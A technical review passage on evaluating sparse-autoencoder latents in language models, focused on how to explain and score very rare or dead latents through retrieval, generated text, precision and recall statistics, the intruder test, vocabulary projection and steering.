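Narrowing the data can also help an SAE learn rare concepts in the first place. Templeton and colleagues suggested that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary with about a billion latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, proposed an alternative that needs less compute, the Specialized Sparse Autoencoder (SSAE). They continue training a general-purpose SAE on text from one domain, without adding latents.

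Their physics experiment started with an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B and a seed sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They searched OpenWebText, a general web collection, for text similar to the seed and retrieved 13.9 million tokens, about 1,500 times the size of the seed. They then trained the SAE on this text for 1,000 steps. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four A6000 GPUs.

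They compared several ways of retrieving the text. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. Dense retrieval compares numerical representations of meaning. TracIn re-ranks the retrieved documents by whether training on them would change the SAE in the same direction as training on the seed.

Muhamed and colleagues evaluated each SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. Dense retrieval did better than BM25, and re-ranking added a small improvement. All of these methods did better than further training on all of OpenWebText. BM25 did much worse on physics text in a different format from the seed.

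Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether the SSAE covered rarer concepts. For each latent, they listed the ten output tokens that its direction promotes most, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SSAE trained with dense retrieval covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the SAE trained further on general text. This evidence is indirect, because a latent can promote a rare token without representing a rare concept.

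Muhamed and colleagues tested a practical use in a second experiment. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They then removed latents linked to gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set. The table shows its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Dictionary | Width | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
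|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialized dictionaries used 8 million tokens retrieved with only five biographies as the seed. At full width, 908 latents were active in the specialized dictionary, compared with 602 in the general one. Before the classifier was retrained, even the cut-down specialized dictionary did slightly better than the full general one, which supports the claim that narrower data can partly replace width. The comparison at 4,096 latents is less fair because Muhamed and colleagues made the small general dictionary by keeping the first 4,096 latents of the large one, without further training. At full width, retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the specialized dictionary's advantage.

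Specialization alone did not make latents easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an explanation from ten activating examples and used it to classify ten others. Its predictions were no better for ordinary SSAEs than for the general-text baseline. They improved only when Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss over a batch of $B$ examples with a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{tL_i}\right).$$

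Here $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. When $t$ is large, the worst-reconstructed examples dominate, so training gives more weight to rare material. Tilting also produced latents that fire more broadly, and Muhamed and colleagues attributed the better explanations to these coarser latents, so the result is weak evidence that rare, specific latents became easier to explain.

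*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs with up to 1,048,576 latents only on medical text, using about 50 million tokens of questions and answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance in activations than comparable Gemma Scope SAEs. One latent responded to infectious mononucleosis. That topic should be far more common in medical questions than in general text, which makes examples easier to find.

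Both methods produce new dictionaries rather than explaining the rare latents in an existing one. Further training can change what a latent responds to, so an explanation of the specialized latent may not fit the original. An SSAE also depends on its seed data, and Muhamed and colleagues warn that it could miss relevant concepts if that data is unrepresentative.

### Generating candidate text

A language model can write new passages that resemble a latent's known examples, and researchers can run the original model on them to see whether the latent fires. Tian and colleagues used this method to measure sensitivity. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and asked it for new texts with the traits those examples share. They left out written explanations because including them made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent.

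In the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 1 million latents, the tested latents fired on 85% to 87% of the generated texts on average. Ten generated texts would therefore provide eight or nine activating examples, while finding ten natural firings of a latent that fires on one in 10 million tokens requires searching about 100 million tokens. However, the 85% to 87% rate comes from latents that had at least 15 examples and still fired on shortened text, so it may not apply to very rare latents.

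Generated examples are also less varied. Tian and colleagues compared the tokens leading up to the activation in pairs of texts for the same latent. At least two consecutive tokens matched in 28% of generated pairs, compared with 18% of natural pairs. A generator given only a few examples may miss other contexts in which the latent fires. An explanation scored on the generated texts may then get a high score for matching the generator's output, even if it leaves out those contexts. Generated text is therefore better for testing a proposed explanation than for estimating how often, or on what range of text, a latent fires.

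### Minimum-firing cutoffs

Most studies leave out latents that have too few activating examples. The minimum may be an explicit cutoff or the number of examples the procedure uses. The table converts four of these minimums into the density at which a latent would meet each one on average.

| Procedure | Firings required | Tokens sampled | Density required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues' explanation and scoring | 140 | 10 million | One in 71,000 |
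| Paulo and colleagues' intervention tests | 200 | 10 million | One in 50,000 |
| Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test | 15 | 2 million | One in 133,000 |
| SAEBench-style scoring | 27 | 2 million | One in 74,000 |

The intervention tests change a latent's activation and measure the effect on the model's output. The last row describes the setup in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which uses the pipeline from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. This setup requires 15 activating passages to write an explanation and 12 more to score it. Very rare latents would normally fail all four requirements.

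The cutoff isn't sharp because the firing count varies with the tokens sampled. If firings are independent, a latent that averages ten firings in 2 million tokens has about an 8% chance of reaching 15.

Other studies use different rules to exclude latents. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses SAE latents to find differences between language models, ignores latents with fewer than ten activations in its dataset. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the percentage of latents that are interpretable after excluding those that did not fire on any of 100,000 inputs. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the average score for 100 latents drawn at random from those that passed filters for activation strength and number of contexts.

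Some procedures replace the latents they reject. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards latents whose activations all fall among their strongest examples, because these latents have no weaker examples to form a separate set. It starts with extra candidates so that 100 latents remain in each group. The groups stay equal in size, but their averages cover only latents that pass the filter.

The corpus also affects which latents pass the cutoff. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 latents from an SAE on Pythia-160M and looked for activating passages in 10,000 short sequences from each of four collections. On the Pile, 258 latents had at least one such passage, but only 143 had ten. On program code, the figures were 223 and 133. Only 190 latents had at least one in all four collections. Van der Ben and colleagues call this a small selection bias, but it could be larger in a very wide dictionary,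 where more latents are near or below the cutoff.

### How missing latents could change an average

A published average describes only the latents that a study could test. Let $u$ be the share of latents below the cutoff, $a$ the average score of those above it, and $b$ the unknown average of those below. The average for the whole dictionary is

$$\bar{s} = (1-u)a + ub.$$

Suppose the tested latents have an average detection score of 0.75. The table shows the average for all latents under three assumptions about the untested ones.

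| Share of latents untested | Untested average 0.50 | Untested average 0.65 | Untested average 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

With a cutoff of 200 firings, the 30% case matches Paulo and colleagues' 131,000-latent dictionary. The 80% case is close to the share of very rare latents in the illustrative dictionary with the widest spread. In the 80% case, a dictionary with the same published score of 0.75 could be barely better than guessing overall, or considerably better than 0.75. Testing more of the common latents would make the 0.75 more precise but would not narrow this range.

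The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because very common latents can also be hard to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. Almost none of the frequently firing latents in its initial comparison had a clear interpretation. The study then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency instead. These results may not carry over to text, but they show that adding rarer latents can either raise or lower average interpretability.

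How much the missing latents matter also depends on what the average is meant to describe. In Paulo and colleagues' dictionary, latents that fired fewer than 200 times account for less than 2% of all firings, partly because half of them never fired. Including them would barely change an average that weights every firing equally, but could substantially change one that weights every latent equally.

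## Writing and scoring an explanation from few examples

Even a long search may find only ten passages that activate a very rare latent. The standard procedure needs 140, so researchers must either split the ten between writing and scoring the explanation or use the same passages for both, which inflates the score.

### Choosing passages for the explainer

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the explainer's passages. Top-activating sampling takes the passages with the strongest activations. Random sampling draws from all of the latent's firings. Quantile sampling draws equal numbers from groups of different strength, as the scoring procedure does. These are the median scores on a test set of more than 500 latents:

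| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The differences between methods are small compared with the spread between latents, since the middle half of the detection scores covered a range of about 0.2 under every method. The methods differed more in their errors. Explanations written from the strongest activations were better for ruling out non-activating passages but missed more of the weak activations than explanations written from the whole range, which were sometimes too vague to be useful, as with the latent for food and leftovers.

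The choice among the three methods makes no difference when a latent has only ten known firings and the explainer sees them all, because each method selects the same ten passages. Ranking these passages puts one in each tenth of the sample, but not necessarily one in each tenth of all the latent's firings. Ten random firings fall on average into only 6.5 of the latent's true deciles of activation strength, and there is a 35% chance that none comes from the strongest decile. If the explainer gets five passages and the scorer gets the other five, the explainer's five cover about four deciles on average.

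An explanation can still be good when the explainer sees only a few passages. When Paulo and colleagues showed it 10 passages instead of 40, the median detection score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, and 60 passages did no better than 40. But they drew those 10 from latents with many firings, so the passages probably came from many different documents, whereas a rare latent's 10 passages may all come from one or two.

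### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

If all ten passages come from one safety data sheet for an industrial solvent, the latent might respond to that solvent, to solvents in general, to hazard warnings or to the layout of data sheets. All four explanations fit the passages equally well. If the latent responds to solvents in general, an explanation that names only that solvent is too narrow, and "safety data sheets" is mostly wrong and far too broad.

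Clustering also hides a latent's secondary uses. If 20% of a latent's firings occur in a second kind of context, there is an 11% chance that a sample of ten independent firings includes none from that context. If the ten come from two documents, each with only one kind of context, the chance is 64%.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured how much explanations can overgeneralize when their examples cover too little. Karne took latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose explanations on Neuronpedia described a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". At the deepest layer tested, these latents failed to fire on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian versions of the same sentences. The failure rate was higher for Serbian in Cyrillic script (34.6%) than in Latin script (25.6%), although the two versions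 differ only in alphabet.

Choosing latents that already fired in English and Russian probably makes the gap between those languages and Serbian look larger than it is, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two scripts. Nothing in the explanations indicated where they would fail. Karne did not study rare latents specifically, but an explainer given ten English passages has no evidence about other languages.

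Experimenting on the model directly can provide more evidence. In *Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation*, a method from *From Input to Output* (2026), an agent probes a latent with short strings of tokens. The resulting explanations predicted activations about as well as those written from corpus examples. Short strings probably work less well for latents that fire only in long contexts.

### Sampling error

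Recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts as fitting the explanation. If true recall is $r$ and the scorer sees $n$ independent activating passages, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}.$$

With a true recall of 0.8, the standard error of the measured recall is about 0.13 for ten passages and 0.04 for a hundred. If the scorer accepts eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94. If it accepts 80 of 100, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87. Passages from the same article are not independent, so the real uncertainty for a rare latent is often larger.

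Some studies score with even fewer passages. Muhamed and colleagues used five activating and five non-activating passages per latent, which gives a standard error of 0.18 at the same recall.

A detection score can look more precise than the recall it includes. Recall makes up only half of a balanced score, and the other half is accuracy on non-activating passages, which researchers can measure precisely because those passages are plentiful. With ten activating passages and many non-activating ones, the standard error of the detection score is about 0.06, half that of recall.

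Small samples also make it risky to write several explanations and keep the best. An explanation with a true recall of 0.5 has a 5% chance of matching at least eight of ten passages. With ten such explanations and independent results, the chance that at least one does so is 43%. The real chance is lower because explanations of the same latent tend to succeed on the same passages. Still, the only safe way to check the chosen explanation is to test it on a fresh set of passages, which a rare latent may not have.

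### Base rates

More activating passages would not fix a second problem, which comes from the non-activating side. Take a latent with a density of one in a million and divide ordinary text into 32-token passages. At most one passage in 31,250 activates the latent. Suppose an explanation has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the scorer wrongly accepts one in a hundred non-activating passages. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, its expected accuracy is

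$$\frac{0.9 + 0.99}{2} = 0.945.$$

Now apply the same explanation to a million ordinary passages. About 32 activate the latent, and the scorer accepts 29 of them. It also accepts about 10,000 of the others. Precision, the share of accepted passages that really activate the latent, is therefore about 0.3%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of passages activate the latent and $f$ is the false-positive rate,

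$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this formula to latents of different densities, assuming one firing per activating passage. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

| Density | Balanced accuracy | Precision on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.945 | 75% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.945 | 22% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.945 | 2.8% |
| One in a million | 0.945 | 0.3% |

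Explanations of a common latent and a very rare one can therefore get the same excellent score even when only the common latent's explanation is useful for finding text that activates it.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether common metrics detect this kind of error. Its "extra labels" test takes the correct concept for a neuron, randomly adds enough false labels to double the number of inputs it covers, and checks whether the score falls by more than 0.001. For the one-in-a-million latent, doubling the number of matching passages would lower balanced accuracy by only 0.000016 but would lower precision from 100% to 50%.

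Across eight settings in vision and language models, balanced accuracy detected the change for 54% of neurons, and recall alone detected it for none. Simulation's correlation score detected it for 60% when computed on a mix of the strongest activations and random text. The F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve, which both combine precision and recall, detected it for more than 99%, as did correlation on an unbiased sample.

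Switching to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is not enough if the test sample stays balanced. In the example above, the explanation has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94 on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but its F1 is below 0.01 at the natural frequency. Muhamed and colleagues reported F1 on balanced sets of ten.

### The "don't stop" case and Neuron to Graph

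Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Bills and colleagues. One unit fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covers every use of "stop" got a high score. The explanation has perfect recall because every activating passage contains the word. Its poor precision shows up only on passages where "stop" appears in some other phrase. If one passage in 500 contains the word, a random set of 100 non-activating passages has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

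Gao and colleagues warn that this failure becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and latents become sparser and more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations was too expensive, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a cheaper method that writes explanations as token patterns instead of sentences. It works as follows:

1. Take up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires.
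2. Shorten each from the left to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining token with padding. If the latent still fires, mark that position as a wildcard that any token can fill.
4. Add padding at the start, to test whether the latent depends on the pattern's position in the text.
5. Combine the resulting patterns, and measure recall on another 16 activating passages.

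A computer can match such patterns against large amounts of text without a language model, which makes measuring precision practical. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost always right but missed nearly half of the firings. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. A single accuracy figure would not show the difference between these failures. Gao and colleagues also used the method to compare dictionaries of different widths.

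N2G extracts more information from each passage than the standard explainer because it tests which tokens the latent needs. For the "don't stop" unit, deleting "don't" would show that "stop" alone is not enough to activate it. But N2G still uses up to 32 firings, and a latent that fires on one token in a million takes 32 million tokens, on average, to produce that many. With fewer passages, the patterns may be little more than copies of the examples. Gao and colleagues also note that N2G can capture only very simple patterns. A latent for sarcasm or for errors in reasoning could have a clear meaning and still score badly.

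### Near-miss negatives

Researchers can make detection stricter by choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones. Paulo and colleagues suggested finding latents with directions similar to the target's and using passages on which those latents fire but the target does not. For the "don't stop" unit, passages containing "stop the car" would be good negatives.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored explanations for random samples of 100 latents from SAEs on eight language models. They measured the probability that the scorer rates an activating passage above a non-activating one, which is 0.5 by chance. The averages for the eight standard SAEs ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with near-miss negatives. About 40% of the explanations' advantage over chance disappeared when the scorer had to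 distinguish similar latents. Swapping the explainer and scorer models gave similar ranges.

Those dictionaries were narrow, with four latents per dimension of the activation vector. In a dictionary with millions of latents, feature splitting gives latents closer neighbours, so the test becomes harder even if the explanations are equally good, and scores are hard to compare across dictionary widths. A very rare latent's neighbours may also be too rare to provide passages for the test. A near-miss score does not measure precision, because the test does not reflect how often near misses occur in ordinary text.

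### Measuring precision and recall separately

For the one-in-a-million latent, even 50% precision at a recall of 0.9 requires a false-positive rate of about one in 35,000. A test with 100 non-activating passages is far too small to measure that. Even if the scorer makes no mistakes on them, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

With 100,000 non-activating passages, the scorer would make about three false positives at that rate, enough for a rough estimate. This would cost about $6 per latent, or $6 million for a million latents, at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 70B. Such a test is feasible for a sample of a few hundred latents, or for latents of special interest.

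An easier check is to generate text from the explanation instead of from known examples. This needs no natural firings, and it would quickly show that "stop" is too broad. It can't show that an explanation is too narrow, because passages written to fit a narrow explanation will usually activate the latent. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in evaluations that rely on generated inputs, and advise against using them alone. For a rare latent, generated passages can reveal false positives, while the few natural ones give a rough estimate of recall.

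### Scoring without an explanation

A low score can mean that the explanation is poor or that the latent has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried to remove the first possibility in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* by scoring latents without explaining them. In their intruder test, a person or language model sees five short passages and tries to pick out the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four all activate it at strengths from the same decile, while the intruder activates other latents. Markers highlight the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. The score is how often the evaluator picks out the intruder, so guessing gives 20%.

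Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs with about 32,000 latents each. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest decile. They found it less than 30% of the time for only one latent in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The human scores correlated better with fuzzing (0.77) than with detection (0.48).

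They also tested a faster method, which uses a small embedding model to turn passages into lists of numbers and measures whether activating passages are closer to each other than to non-activating ones. Its correlation with the human scores was 0.42, and rose to 0.78 after they fine-tuned the embedding model for the task.

Neither test requires anyone to put a latent's meaning into words, but both need activating passages. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* gave each latent between 24 and 54 intruder trials, and 61 of 141 latents scored significantly above chance. With 24 trials, a latent needs at least nine correct answers to meet that standard. Ten activating passages are enough for only two trials with no passages in common. Random guessing would get both right 4% of the time, but for a latent with the average human score of 64%, both answers would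 be right only 41% of the time. Reusing passages in different combinations gives more trials but little new information.

A more serious problem arises when all four activating passages come from the same article, because an evaluator can then find the intruder by its topic even if the latent has no clear meaning. Rare latents could therefore look more interpretable than common ones merely because they fire in fewer documents. Drawing each passage from a different document would prevent this, but many rare latents fire in too few documents. Taking the intruder from the same article as the activating passages would also prevent it.

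The intruder test also doesn't measure the boundaries of what a latent responds to. Four passages containing "don't stop" stand out from a randomly chosen fifth passage whether the latent responds only to that phrase or to every use of "stop".

### Human explanations and a possible ceiling

More careful investigation should produce better explanations from the same passages. In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 explanations generated for latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary by Delphi, the library behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. They judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the latent's effect on the model's output would have been a better explanation. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

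They then built an agent that could propose an explanation, write passages to test it, change the latent's activation and revise. For one latent, it wrote sentences about music videos and found that the latent responds to recorded evidence and not to the word "video" in general. They also asked interpretability researchers to write explanations with similar tools. The average scores on 27 latents were:

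| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best overall score on only one latent. For another, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which token the latent fires on in each phrase, scored 59%.

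Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the latents themselves may limit scores, because split or mixed latents have no short, accurate description. They call their evidence for this weak. In support of the idea, the best score by any method averaged 92% for latents with more than half of their activations on a single token, but 77% for those whose activations were spread most widely.

The low human scores are better evidence of a problem with the scoring. The experts tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, and the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, seemed to have trouble applying their qualifications. The human explanations scored almost the same as the others on the embedding test, which only measures how similar an explanation is to the passages. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found that human explanations of 100 latents scored about the same as those from Llama 70B, so explanations don't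 score worse simply because humans wrote them.

The agent's behaviour also suggests that the scores reward the wrong things. In one run, it reworded an explanation 45 times in a row for a gain of two percentage points, without investigating the latent further. With only ten activating passages, such a search could easily overfit the sample. The agent's tests on passages it writes itself are more promising for rare latents, since they can reveal an overly broad explanation without requiring more natural activations. These tests cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, or at least $390,000 for a million latents, compared with $200 for writing the explanations the standard way.

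## Explaining latents that almost never fire

Even a latent with no activating passages has weights. Its encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. To describe what the latent would do if it fired, researchers can compare the decoder direction with the model's vocabulary, or add that direction to the model's activations and see how the output changes.

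### Reading the decoder direction against the vocabulary

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying its final activation vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The same multiplication works on a latent's decoder direction $v_i$:

$$\ell_i = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_i),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before unembedding. The highest entries of $\ell_i$ belong to the tokens the latent promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most.

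In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and asked it to describe the latent. They call this method VocabProj. Their second method, TokenChange, also captures effects that pass through the model's later layers. They ran the model on 32 random passages with the latent's activation held at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's logit. They then gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

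VocabProj takes little compute even for very wide dictionaries. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, multiplying out all 16.8 million latents of the illustrative dictionary would take under three minutes on the GPU assumed earlier, compared with about two hours to run 10 million tokens of text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 9,600 latents from SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, with widths from about 16,000 to 128,000. They tested each description in two ways:

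- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average.
- **Output test.** The model continued three open-ended prompts while the researchers amplified the latent, and again while they amplified each of two random latents. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing gives 33%.

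These are pass rates on the input test. The last column combines VocabProj and TokenChange. MLP layers are the parts of the model that process each token separately.

| Latents | Described from activating text | Described from the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-2, MLP | 40% | 7% |

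On the output test, descriptions based on the decoder direction usually did as well as or better than those based on activating text. For GPT-2's MLP latents, they passed 41% of the time, against 34%. The decoder direction is therefore a reasonable guide to a latent's effect but often a poor guide to what activates it. For example, one latent fired on references to political events but promoted tokens about days, weeks and months.

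The comparison used existing descriptions written from activating text, so it can't measure how accurate the methods are for dead latents. Both methods are also limited to concepts that vocabulary tokens can express, so they would work poorly on a latent that tracks position in the text, for example.

### Steering and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues scored explanations of a latent's effect on output by steering, which means changing the latent's activation while the model generates text. They call this method intervention scoring. For each latent, they collected 40 passages on which it fired and cut each one at the first token where it fired. They gave an explainer model ten of these prompts, along with the next tokens whose probabilities steering raised most, and it wrote a short explanation. They used the other 30 prompts for scoring.

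For each scoring prompt $x$, the model generated up to eight tokens with the intervention and up to eight without it. A scorer model then measured how much more probable the explanation $y$ became after reading the steered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{g' \sim G_I(x)} \log p(y \mid g') - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)} \log p(y \mid g)\right].$$

Here $G_I(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the distributions of text generated with and without the intervention. A positive score means the steered text makes the explanation more likely.

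Strong steering can make almost any latent look interpretable, because it can force the model to repeat the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared latents at a fixed intervention strength, defined as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from $P$ to $P_I$. For each latent, a binary search adjusted the size of the intervention until $\sigma$ was within 10% of a target.

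At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than latents from a randomly initialised SAE, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Intervention scores had a weak negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents that were hard to explain from activating text had, on average, slightly more describable effects. One latent made the model produce words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6. In early layers, intervention scores were low for nearly all latents.

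None of these latents was rare, because Paulo and colleagues excluded any that fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens. Researchers could steer with a dead latent's direction on ordinary prompts, but they would have no passages on which it fires naturally. The random SAE would be a useful baseline for this test. If a dead latent's effects are no easier to describe than those of random directions, the latent probably doesn't represent anything meaningful.

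### The weight-based account

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret a latent from the weights. They compare its decoder direction with the unembedding matrix, as VocabProj does, to suggest which tokens the latent promotes. They also compare its encoder direction with the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) to suggest which tokens activate it.

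A latent counts as semantic if its token scores pass three tests. The ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores must be concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens. The cutoff for each test is the median value in one reference layer. For the decoder side, that layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model.

On the decoder side, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests on average. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. For the 9B model, the share fell from 51% to 10% as Liu and Deng moved the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer latents passed on the decoder side, but many passed on the encoder side. The reverse held in late layers. Failing the decoder-side tests is therefore weak evidence that an early-layer latent is meaningless.

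Llama 3 70B's judgments of whether a latent's top five tokens had one coherent meaning largely matched these classifications, with an average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.83. The comparison excluded borderline cases, using only latents that had passed all three tests or failed all three. It also checked only whether the tokens belonged together, not whether the latent fired on the concept they shared.

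For stronger evidence, Liu and Deng zeroed the activations of up to 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the passage that activated it most. They measured how much the logit of the latent's top token changed, then repeated this with a non-semantic latent of similar decoder length that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and at most 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

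A latent with no clear token reading may instead influence attention, which moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query at one position and compares it with keys at earlier positions. Liu and Deng projected every decoder direction into the next layer's queries and keys, then simulated how each latent's query would divide attention among the keys of all latents. For 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama, more than 95% of the attention went to ten or fewer other latents in at least one head. Removing such a latent where it fired typically changed the predicted head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent.

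The weight readings cover whole dictionaries, including any dead latents, but dead latents have no separate figures. The removal tests cover only latents that fire. The attention simulation makes every latent compete with the entire dictionary, although only a small fraction are active on any real token. Liu and Deng suggest that this makes the test stricter in wider dictionaries, where feature splitting can also weaken each latent's measured role. Their dictionaries had 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B and 32,768 for Llama, so the pass rates may not hold for dictionaries with millions.

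### SAEVerbalizer

A language model can also learn to put a direction into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give a model a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and add a latent's decoder direction to the activations of its last four tokens:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

Here $h_s$ is the activation vector at position $s$, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of these vectors, and $\alpha = 0.2$ sets the strength of the injection. The model receives no activating text. Meng and colleagues train the layers after the injection point to complete the prompt with the latent's existing explanation from Neuronpedia.

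The best version used Gemma 3 27B, an SAE with about 262,000 latents and 48,000 training explanations. Another language model judged whether each new explanation agreed with the Neuronpedia one:

| Test latents | Number | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled across the dictionary, same quality standard as training | 1,000 | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| Sampled across the dictionary, stricter standard | 1,000 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
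| Low index numbers, stricter standard | 200 | 2.5% | 80.5% |

This SAE's training gives priority to latents with low index numbers, which may be why those latents scored best. Without further training, the same verbalizer also worked on a narrower SAE from the same layer, but there the low-index latents did worse than the others (56.5% against 65.9%). The first result therefore doesn't establish that latents with high training priority are easier to verbalize.

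Agreement with the reference doesn't establish that an explanation is accurate, because the judge also accepted explanations that were broader or narrower than the reference, or directly associated with it, and the reference itself could be wrong. Meng and colleagues also tested only latents with a coherent set of activating examples and a matching explanation. When they inspected 200 random latents from another layer's SAE, only 23 had both. Dead latents couldn't qualify, so the agreement rates don't measure whether the verbalizer can describe them correctly.

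### Activating latents thought to be dead

Researchers can test a description of a dead latent by generating text from it and checking whether the latent fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this on 1,850 Gemma 2 2B latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead. By their account, Neuronpedia's sample was 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 73% chance of never firing in that sample.

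For each latent, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions. The researchers also built 1,450 short sequences from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange identified. They ran the model on all these prompts and counted a latent as revived if any prompt activated it.

This revived 491 residual-stream latents (62%) but only 85 MLP latents (9.1%). Of the 576 revived latents, 423 fired on a prompt consisting of the start-of-sequence marker and one sampled token, and 70 fired on a sentence written by Gemini. One of these 70, described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics", fired on a sentence about player agency and branching narratives, and amplifying it made the model write about games.

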